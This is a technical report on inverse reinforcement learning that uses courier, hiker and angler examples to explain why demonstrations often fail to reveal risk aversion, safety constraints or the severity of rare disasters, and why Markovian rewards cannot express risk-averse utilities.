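# Inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrations do not show the risk or safety criterion

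## Learning from demonstrations, and what risk and safety add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that scores behaviour, and a program searches for behaviour that scores highly. In IRL, the program starts from behaviour and looks for a scoring rule that would explain it. IRL suits tasks that are easier to show than to score. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, asks what a cyclist is optimising, a question few cyclists could answer.

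Recordings of careful driving contain few accidents, so they give little indication of how much the driver would give up to avoid one. The same is true of a limit the driver never approached, or a dislike of uncertainty that no recorded choice tested. A program can therefore reproduce the recordings well without learning what made the driver careful.

### A courier's choice of route

A courier drives from a depot to a customer, either over a bridge or round a ring road. A *state* is a situation the courier can be in: at the depot, on a clear bridge, on a blocked bridge, or on the ring road. An *action* is a choice the courier can make in a state. If the courier chooses the bridge, it is clear on 95 trips in 100 and blocked on the other 5. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

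A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and a cost is a negative reward. Crossing the clear bridge has a cost of 1, sitting on the blocked bridge has a cost of 21, and the ring road always has a cost of 2.5. The *return* is the sum of rewards along one run. On long tasks, researchers usually discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, with γ between 0 and 1. The courier's trips are short enough to leave this out. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

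The standard objective is to maximise expected return, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines as the average return over all chance outcomes. The bridge has an average cost of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2, so this objective favours the bridge, though many sensible couriers would take the ring road.

### Copying actions

The simplest way to learn from the courier is to record pairs of state and action and train a model to predict the action from the state. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and it involves no reward. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the learner into states the demonstrator never visited, where the model has no training and makes larger errors. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this covariate shift and warn of potentially catastrophic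 failures.

Training minimises the average error over the recorded pairs, so rare states carry little weight. Twenty recorded bridge crossings have a 36% chance of including no blockage, and the model then has no example of what the courier does when the bridge is blocked.

### Inferring a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They first characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards, P* the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ the same table if the demonstrator took action a in every state. The value of each state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity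 matrix.

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better next state on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, derives this in a few lines: the reward of the present state is the same whatever the courier does, so it drops out, leaving P*V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives the condition

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

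These constraints on R are linear and easy to solve by computer, but they are very weak. As Parr points out, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any policy, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards by preferring ones that make the demonstrator's actions much better than the alternatives, with a cap on their size and a penalty that favours few nonzero rewards. Those preferences are reasonable, but they come from the designer and are not evidence about the demonstrator.

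In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng then showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes of delay or miles of motorway. Expected return is therefore the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals earns the same expected return whatever the weights are.

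The guarantee covers only the average. If cost is the only feature, a tunnel that always costs 2 matches the bridge perfectly, even though a courier who takes the bridge loses 21 on every twentieth trip, a loss that never happens in the tunnel.

Many policies, and many rewards, can still match the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses among them by using the maximum entropy distribution over paths, which is the most spread-out distribution that matches the totals. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the list of feature totals along the path and θ is the list of reward weights. Higher-reward paths are exponentially more likely, and paths with equal reward are equally likely. Fitting moves θ in the direction of the demonstrated feature totals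 minus the model's totals until the two agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and 22 features of roads and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes overlapped the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The researchers listed safety and stress among the things drivers trade off, but they modelled the road network as deterministic, so any dislike of unpredictable delay could enter the fitted reward only as a fixed penalty on some kind of road or turn.

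For environments with random outcomes, they offered an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. It weights each path by the probability of its outcomes times the exponential of its reward. In the courier's case, if each unit of cost reduces the reward by one, the approximation gives an 81% probability of taking the bridge. Raising the cost of a blockage from 21 to 210 leaves that probability at 81%, because the exponential of −21 is already practically zero. Gleave and Toyer trace the fault to the use of an entropy that includes the randomness of the environment as well as the randomness of the demonstrator's choices. This creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

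Their remedy, also due to Ziebart, is maximum *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choice of action, given what the demonstrator knew at the time. The courier's probability of taking the bridge is then 62% when a blockage costs 21 and about one in 8,000 when it costs 210. This is an improvement, but the method is risk-neutral because it uses only the average cost of each route. The causal version is still used, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which adopts it because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

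### Matching how often the demonstrator does what

Fitting a reward usually means solving a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether this is necessary for a learner that only needs to act. Their method, GAIL, uses the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Expected cost is the sum over all pairs of occupancy times cost. A courier who always takes the bridge has an occupancy of 0.95 on "drive across the clear bridge" and 0.05 on "wait on the blocked bridge", so the expected cost is again 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2.

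Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted cost function, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred costs, yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match. GAIL therefore skips inferring them and trains a policy against a classifier. The classifier estimates whether a state-action pair came from the learner or the demonstrator, and training adjusts the policy until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. In the form that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference between two distributions) between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus.

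If the learner's occupancy measure matched the demonstrator's exactly, and the demonstrator's choices depended only on the current state, the learner would have the demonstrator's policy and therefore the same exposure to risk. But in a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations, and Ho and Ermon acknowledge that an exact match to the demonstrations would forbid those pairs merely for lack of data. GAIL therefore matches occupancy only approximately, and policies with similar occupancy can have very different bad outcomes. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that two policies whose occupancy measures lie within a distance δ can differ by at least ten times δ in the average cost of their worst tenth of runs.

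### Four forms the missing criterion can take

A courier who prefers the ring road could have any of several criteria in mind.

One is a *risk measure*, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The mean is the simplest example. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Of 100 trips by bridge, 95 cost 1 and 5 cost 21, so the mean is 2. The worst tenth consists of the five bad trips and five ordinary ones, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is (5 × 21 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 11. The ring road costs 2.5 every time, so its mean and CVaR are both 2.5. The bridge is therefore better than the ring road by the mean but worse by CVaR.

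Throughout, α is the share of *worst* outcomes. Some authors label the same quantity by the remaining share, writing 0.9 where this report writes 0.1. Setting α to 1 gives the mean, and shrinking it towards 0 approaches the worst case. For the bridge, CVaR is 1 + 1/α when α is at least 0.05, so the ring road is the better choice at every α below two thirds.

Lacotte and colleagues use an equivalent formula suited to computation, in which CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α, where C is the cost of a run and E the average. For the bridge, the best threshold is 1, which gives a CVaR of 1 + (0.05 × 20) / 0.1 = 11. That threshold is the *value at risk*, the lowest cost that at most a share α of runs exceed. Value at risk is a poor guide here because the bridge's is 1, lower than the ring road's, and would stay at 1 however high the cost of a blockage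 became.

CVaR and the mean are both *coherent* risk measures, which means they satisfy four axioms. If one route costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high. Adding a fixed toll to every outcome raises the risk by the amount of the toll. Doubling every cost doubles the risk. The risk of two uncertain costs combined is at most the sum of their separate risks. Weighted averages of the mean and CVaR are also coherent, and several methods for learning from a risk-averse demonstrator rely on them.

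The courier might instead have a *utility function*, a curve applied to each trip's return before averaging. If the curve is concave, each additional unit of loss lowers utility by more than the last. For example, if the harm of a trip grows as the square of its cost, the average harm is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 441 = 23 for the bridge and 6.25 for the ring road. A trip's utility depends only on its own return, whereas its weight in CVaR depends on how it ranks among the other trips.

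A *constraint* is a limit that behaviour must respect, however much reward it loses. Suppose the courier's employer allows at most one trip in 100 to cost more than 10. Taking the bridge breaks this limit, and would still break it if clear crossings were free.

Last, the reward may contain a *severe penalty for a rare event*. Suppose the bridge collapses under one crossing in 100,000, with a penalty of 1,000,000. That adds an average penalty of 10 per crossing, which is enough to decide whether to take the bridge. An ordinary reward function can include this penalty, and average return accounts for it. The difficulty is getting evidence of it, because 100 recorded crossings have about one chance in 1,000 of including a collapse.

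Confusing these forms can lead a learner to make the wrong choice in a new situation. Suppose a blockage costs 21 and the courier takes the ring road because they follow CVaR. Given the other costs, a standard IRL method would explain this choice by inferring that a blockage costs at least 31, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 31 = 2.5. If the bridge were certain to be blocked, the learner would then accept a detour costing 30, which the courier would refuse because the blockage costs only 21.

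### Outcome risk and reward uncertainty

All the calculations so far concern *outcome risk*, which is chance in the world. The courier knows how bad a blockage would be but not whether one will happen. *Reward uncertainty* is the learner's doubt about which reward is right. Bayesian IRL represents that doubt as a probability for each candidate reward, given the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

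CVaR applies to either, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to a blockage costing 21 and a 10% probability to it costing 201. The bridge's average cost is then 2 under the first candidate and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 201 = 11 under the second. The CVaR of that average over the worst tenth of the learner's *beliefs* is 11, the same as the earlier figure for the worst tenth of *trips*. Asking the courier what a blockage costs could remove the uncertainty about the cost, but it wouldn't change the chance that the bridge is blocked.

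### Three situations that call for different methods

Sometimes the demonstrator has a risk or safety criterion, but the demonstrations do not show it. The courier dreads the blocked bridge, but the recordings come from weeks when roadworks closed the ring road and left no choice. Recordings of situations where the courier had a real choice would help to identify the criterion. A method succeeds here if it predicts what the courier would do in those situations.

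In other cases the designer wants more safety than the demonstrator showed. For example, the firm would rather its automated vans did not gamble on the bridge, although the courier is happy to. The firm's preference can't be learned from more recordings of the courier, so someone has to add it, and the vans should not be judged by how closely they resemble the courier. Lacotte and colleagues, whose method aims to do at least as well as the demonstrator on risk, left a learner more risk-averse than its demonstrator to future work.

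The learner may also have to act without knowing which reward is right. It can hedge across the candidates, but the drive will then be longer than necessary if the milder one is true. This hedging is separate from the courier's own attitude to risk, since a learner can be cautious about its uncertainty over the reward while imitating a risk-seeking courier. A single project may face all of these problems, and a method built for one may not address the others.

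## Why demonstrations do not show how bad a disaster would be

A hiker wants to reach a mountain hut, and arriving gives a reward of 10. A short path along a ledge has a penalty of 1 and a 1% chance of a fall, which adds a penalty of L and means the hiker never reaches the hut. A long path through the valley is safe but has a penalty of 3. The valley's return is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, and the ledge's expected return is 0.99 × 10 − 1 − 0.01L = 8.9 − 0.01L. A hiker who maximises expected return takes the valley whenever L exceeds 190. Watching this hiker take the valley, even a thousand times, shows only that L is at least 190.

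Suppose two learners study these recordings. One assumes that the loss from a fall, L, is 200, the other that it is 1,000,000, and both reproduce the hiker's choice. They then come to a wider ledge where the chance of a fall is only 0.01%. Here the valley is better only if L exceeds 19,990, so the first learner takes the ledge and the second takes the valley. If L is really 1,000,000, taking the ledge means accepting an average loss of 100 to save 2. If L is really 200, taking the valley wastes almost 2 on every trip.

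If the chance of a fall is p, the valley is better when L is more than 2/p − 10. Each refusal of a risk gives a lower bound on L, and only an accepted risk gives an upper bound. A hiker who refuses the ledge at 1% and accepts it at 0.01% has an L between 190 and 19,990. If L is 1,000,000, the hiker changes path at a risk of about two in a million, and few recordings contain choices about risks that small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) remarks that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention to avoid danger. Its method uses observations of an agent that is still learning and therefore still makes mistakes.

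A skilled hiker's occasional mistakes also give some information about L, but very little when L is large. Suppose the hiker is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose each path with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and L = 200, the hiker takes the ledge on about 48% of trips. With L = 1,000 that falls to one trip in 3,300, and with L = 2,000 to one in 73 million. An observer who knew the exact frequency could work out L, but could not distinguish 2,000 from 1,000,000 using any realistic set of recordings.

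### What behaviour leaves open

The *feasible set* contains every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations. If the learner knows everything about the hiker's reward except L, the set is every L from 190 upwards. Usually the learner knows much less and the set is much larger. (Utility functions and constraints have feasible sets too.)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with the demonstrations when the demonstrator is modelled as optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or maximum causal entropy. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, so walking the ledge can have one reward if the hiker arrives and another if the hiker falls.

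*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines the two kinds of change to a reward that matter most. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a run, each later state's number is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore moves some of the reward earlier or later. *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same.

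S′-redistribution can remove the penalty for a disaster without changing the average reward of any action. If a fall carries a penalty of 200, the ledge is worth 6.9 on average. Suppose instead that a fall has no penalty beyond missing the hut, but the ledge is muddy, which carries a penalty of 2 on every trip. The ledge is again worth 8.9 − 2 = 6.9. Recorded trips on this mountain therefore cannot show whether a hiker fears falling or hates mud, however many trips there are.

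On another mountain, the ledge has a 10% chance of a fall and the valley has a penalty of 5, so the valley is worth 10 − 5 = 5. A learner that explained the demonstrations by a penalty for mud values the ledge at 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 2 = 6 and takes it. But the true penalty for a fall is 200, so the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 200 = −12.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same is true of maximum causal entropy policies. Neither change alters the ranking of policies in the demonstrator's environment. With unlimited data and a correct model, the remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless as long as the learner stays in that environment.

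An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because the rewards that fit its demonstrations share the same best actions but, outside trivial cases, can rank everything else differently. For example, the learners that assume 200 and 1,000,000 both rank the valley above the ledge but differ on how much is at stake. If several actions are equally good and the demonstrator shows only some of them, the learner may not even recover the full set of best policies.

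### Moving to a new environment

The hiker's new mountain is an example of a more general problem. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are by removing the parts that do not affect the ranking of policies, rescaling what is left and taking the distance. The result runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 1, the maximum. They proved that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 in the new environment.

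One example is a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the demonstrator behaves the same under either. If the grid stops being slippery, a step to the right always lands directly right, which is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

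Changing the discount factor can do similar damage when potential shaping has altered the reward. Suppose a route has two legs, and shaping adds 0.99X to the reward for the first leg and subtracts X from the reward for the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel exactly. With 0.95, they add 0.04X to the value of taking this route, and X can be arbitrarily large.

These worst cases include some strange rewards, such as the one that gives a bonus for diagonal slips. A learner can rule many of them out by considering only simple rewards, but this works only if the true reward is simple too. Observing the demonstrator in more than one environment also helps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for any transition probabilities if the learner observes experts in at least two sufficiently different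 environments. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only local changes in those probabilities.

It is easy to see why a second environment helps the hiker's observer. On the ledge with a 1% risk, falls and mud both cost 2 per trip. On the ledge with a 0.01% risk, falls cost 0.02 and mud still costs 2. A hiker who fears falling will happily take the safer ledge, and one who hates mud will not. (Recordings of several tasks that share a danger can help for much the same reason.)

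In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments for demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

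*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when one environment does not exercise every aspect of the reward, even unlimited idealised feedback from that environment leaves the reward ambiguous. In tests on 200 random layouts, the amount of remaining ambiguity depended on the layout.

For disasters, I think the harder problem is finding an informative enough environment. Villin and colleagues measure the information in an environment by how much the expert's policy would change if the reward changed. For the noisy hiker with L = 1,000, a ledge with a 1% risk provides very little information, because the hiker almost never takes it. The most informative ledge has a risk of about 0.33%, which the hiker accepts about one time in five. The most informative risk gets smaller as the disaster gets worse, and the demonstrator has to judge it accurately.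 Where a fall is impossible, behaviour provides no information about L. In the more general setting of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined on events that have zero probability under the demonstrator's behaviour.

### When the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator

So far the learner has known how the hiker makes decisions. Suppose now that it is wrong about this. It observes the hiker taking the valley instead of a ledge with a 1% risk, and concludes that L exceeds 190. If the ledge was closed that day, the choice is no evidence about L. If the hiker wrongly believed the risk was 10%, an L just over 10 would explain the choice. If the hiker believed it was 0.1%, L must exceed 1,990.

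The hiker may also be risk-averse. A hiker who follows CVaR over the worst tenth of trips takes the valley whenever L exceeds 10, whereas a risk-neutral hiker does so only when L exceeds 190. As with the courier, a learner that assumes risk neutrality would therefore infer too severe a disaster. None of the three standard models allows for risk aversion, and Skalse and Abate leave it to future work.

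Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay republished on the AI Alignment Forum, group such errors under the demonstrator's available actions, information and long-term plans. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes near-optimal behaviour assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because under that assumption she would have started at once if she cared. A model that allows for her overweighting the present never assigns this a high probability.

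Predictive accuracy may not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a better model with a few small flaws could score lower. Rare disasters pose a similar problem because almost all the data comes from days when nothing went wrong.

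Skalse and Abate also proved which modelling errors are harmless. If the learner needs the correct ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy. If the learner needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model also tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The optimality model tolerates no error. For all three models, an arbitrarily small mistake about the transition probabilities or the discount factor can leave the inferred reward 0.5 or more away from the true one on the scale from 0 to 1.

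Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. This too is a worst-case result. For small errors in the observed policy, for example, the proof relies on rewards close to zero, under which the demonstrator hardly cares what happens, and the researchers accept that such rewards are unlikely in practice. The hiker's case is less extreme but still troubling, because a tenfold error about the believed risk shifts the bound on L by a factor of ten or more.

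Learning a model of the demonstrator along with the reward does not obviously solve this. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner that favours the simplest combination of reward and demonstrator model can always choose a degenerate one.

### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Only accepted risks put an upper bound on L, so a less careful hiker could be useful. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give a way to learn from such people. For each demonstrator, someone sets a limit on how far that demonstrator's expected return can fall below the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

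Suppose one hiker takes the valley and is optimal, so L is at least 190. Another takes the ledge, and we declare that choice at most 0.5 worse than the best. Then 8.9 − 0.01L is at least 6.5, so L is at most 240. Together, the two choices place L between 190 and 240, while either alone would give only one of these limits. This precision comes largely from the declared bound. With a bound of 5, L could be as high as 690. If L is really 1,000, the ledge is 8.1 worse than the valley, and a declared bound of 0.5 would rule out the true value of L.

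Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that the true reward stays in it if the declared bounds are correct. When rewards are scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their declared bound is less than α/N. Here α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and N is the number of pairs already visited.

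They also gave two conditions for recovering rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal or nearly so. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with some demonstrator whose declared bound is nearly exact, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal.

The main test was a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy baseline, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and the learner was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With all five demonstrators, the learned reward was higher for the optimal answer than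 for a near miss 75% of the time. The baseline averaged 32%.

These tests concern missing skills, and disasters are harder to learn about from demonstrations. If no demonstrator ever falls, the feasible set includes a reward that penalises only falling, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. It also includes a constant reward, under which falling does not matter. Kim and colleagues choose among the feasible rewards by maximising the demonstrators' advantage over a poor baseline policy. This excludes the constant reward, but the inferred severity of a fall then depends on which baseline the designer picked. A learner could instead plan for many candidate rewards at once.

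### Care as evidence of severity

People often reveal their fear of a disaster by acting carefully near it, such as by slowing down or holding on with both hands. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, proposed using such signs of care to distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. They point out that a young animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's reaction, without seeing an attack.

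The hiker's ledge shows why this could work. Suppose the ledge is now the only path, and the hiker chooses a level of care c. Each level reduces the hiker's reward by 0.1 and halves the chance of a fall, which is 0.01 × 2^(−c). The hiker chooses c = 5. Moving from level 4 to level 5 reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × (L + 10)/32, where 10 is the value of the hut. This reduction must be at least 0.1, so L is at least 310. Moving to level 6 would reduce the expected loss by a further 0.01 × (L + 10)/64, which must be at most 0.1, so L is at most 630.

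This one choice gives both a lower and an upper bound on L, even though the hiker never fell and we observed only one mountain. The hiker stopped short of maximum care, accepting some risk to avoid a known amount of extra effort. Each extra level of care corresponds to a doubling of L + 10, so a modest range of levels covers a huge range of severities. But a hiker who chooses the top level, 14, reveals only that L is at least 163,830.

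Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on a 4 by 6 grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Entering a cliff square ends the run with a very large penalty. For each move, the agent chooses a direction and a level of care, c. It moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and the penalty for moving rises linearly with c. Hanslope and Aitchison computed the optimal policy for 14 levels of care. It was more careful near the cliff and often moved away from it.

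They then compared three learners:

| Learner | Demonstrations | Recovered penalty for the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy baseline, no levels of care | 10,000 simulated runs | Far too small |
| Margin method with care | 100 simulated runs | Severe |
| Loss-based method with care | 10 runs played by one of the authors | Severe, with considerable variability in the inferred rewards |

The human player held down a key for longer to take more care, and a bar on the screen displayed the cost.

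Care may not account for all of the hundredfold or thousandfold difference in how informative the table's demonstrations are. The baseline also uses a different algorithm, and its moves never slip, so its agent falls only by choosing to step off the cliff. Under the baseline's Boltzmann-style model, the probability of that choice shrinks exponentially with the penalty. With β = 1, an agent for whom stepping off is 50 worse than the alternative would do it about once in 5 × 10²¹ visits. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that the baseline needs far more samples, but for a severe penalty no feasible number would be enough.

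The margin method also has a built-in tendency to infer severe penalties. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm, it chooses the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the next-best actions by as much as possible. Hanslope and Aitchison capped rewards at 1,000 and set the penalty on large rewards to zero. In the hiker's original choice between valley and ledge, where care plays no part, the valley's margin is 0.01L − 1.9. This margin increases with L without limit, so under the same rule the learner sets the penalty for a fall to whatever the cap is, whether 1,000 or 1,000,000.

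When the demonstrator can choose among levels of care, the margin rule has much less influence on the inferred penalty. For the hiker who chose c = 5, raising L increases the margin over level 4 but reduces the margin over level 6. The smaller of the two margins is greatest at L ≈ 417, for any cap above that value. The hiker's choice limits L to between 310 and 630, and the rule picks a point in that range. On the grid, though, the cap could still determine the penalty wherever the demonstrator uses the top level of care or turns away from the cliff. Repeating the experiment with a cap of 10,000 would show how much the cap matters.

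The estimate also depends on what the learner is told about care. In their appendix, Hanslope and Aitchison fix the penalties for actions and solve only for the rewards of states, so the learner is given the penalty for care. It is also given the effect of care on the risk. If each level of care actually carries a penalty of 0.01 for the hiker instead of 0.1, the range for L falls to between 22 and 54. If the hiker believes that the risk without care is 0.1% instead of 1%, the range rises to between 3,190 and 6,390. Outside a game, no bar displays the penalty for care, and people may slow down out of habit or because someone is watching.

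The human result deserves the most caution because the player was an author who knew the environment and the experiment's purpose. The loss function also gives no basis for choosing among rewards that make the player's preferred actions come out best.

Hanslope and Aitchison claim that a demonstrator's care separates catastrophes from undesirable outcomes, but they report results only for a cliff with a very large penalty. A method that always inferred a severe penalty would also pass this test. The most useful missing test would use a cliff with a small penalty. The claim would be much stronger if the same method, with the same cap, recovered that small penalty from a demonstrator who took little care near the edge.

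## Why risk aversion usually cannot be written as a reward

An angler chooses where to fish each afternoon. Staying inshore always yields 5 fish. Going offshore yields 11 or none with equal probability, an average of 5.5. An angler who maximises the expected catch goes offshore, but a risk-averse one may stay inshore. A designer could make a program behave like the risk-averse angler by changing the reward so that staying inshore has the higher average. For this one choice, a penalty of 1 for going offshore is enough.

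Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked how far this trick extends when the reward is *Markovian*, meaning a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Most IRL methods search only among Markovian rewards, so they cannot infer anything that these rewards cannot express.

### Two meanings of "expressing a task"

In the weaker sense, a task is a policy, and a reward expresses the task if the policy is optimal under that reward. Such a reward always exists if the policy is stationary (the same rule at every step) and deterministic (one action in each state). The designer can give 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action. This works whether or not the policy is risk-averse, because the reward only encodes which action the policy takes in each state.

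Some behaviours cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward. No such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. A Markovian reward also cannot express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some sets of acceptable policies, and some rankings of policies or of runs, have no Markovian reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a reward when one exists.

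In the stronger sense, a task is a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses it if expected return gives the same ranking. Skalse and Abate mainly use this sense because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The copied reward ranks these policies poorly, since it penalises a trip offshore in a storm no more than one in calm weather.

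### Why past gains matter

Suppose the risk-averse angler's utility is the square root of the day's total catch. After an empty morning, staying inshore is worth √5 = 2.236 and going offshore is worth ½√11 = 1.658 on average. With 100 fish already in the boat, staying inshore is worth √105 = 10.247 and going offshore is worth ½(√111 + √100) = 10.268 on average. The angler should therefore stay inshore with 10 fish or fewer in the boat and go offshore with more.

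Suppose an angler decides how much risk to take in the afternoon based on the morning's catch. If the state does not record that catch, no Markovian reward can make the angler's rule the only best policy, because the afternoon state is the same after a good or bad morning, and in that state either one action is better or the two tie. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reports a small study in which people did seem to let past gains affect such choices.

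Ignoring the past may reduce utility only slightly. If empty mornings and 100-fish mornings are equally common, the angler's rule has an average utility of 6.252, and always staying inshore has 6.242. But the past matters much more for other criteria. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the objective is the mean of the total minus more than 2 times its variance, the best policy is to add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1. The total is then always 1, which a policy that ignores the first award cannot guarantee.

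### The theorem

The angler's case shows that one utility function causes trouble in one environment. Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate is much more general. Take two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor γ, which is at least 0.5 and below 1, and call their returns G₁ and G₂. Suppose that G₁ and G₂ put all conceivable runs in the same order. Then there are constants a and b, with b positive, such that

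G₁ = b·G₂ + a for every run.

Each return is an *affine* function of the other, so a designer who keeps the order of runs can rescale the return or add a constant to it, but cannot apply a nonlinear function to it.

A concave utility function is such a bend, although it keeps individual runs in the same order. By the theorem, no Markovian reward has a return equal to such a utility, unless the original return is the same for every run. This excludes all three of the standard risk-averse utility functions, in which α sets the degree of risk aversion:

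| Utility | Formula | As past gains grow, the person becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−αG) | Neither more nor less cautious |
| Isoelastic | (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or ln G when α = 1 | Less cautious |
| Quadratic | G − αG², for G up to 1/(2α) | More cautious |

The square root is the isoelastic case with α = ½, apart from a stretch and a shift.

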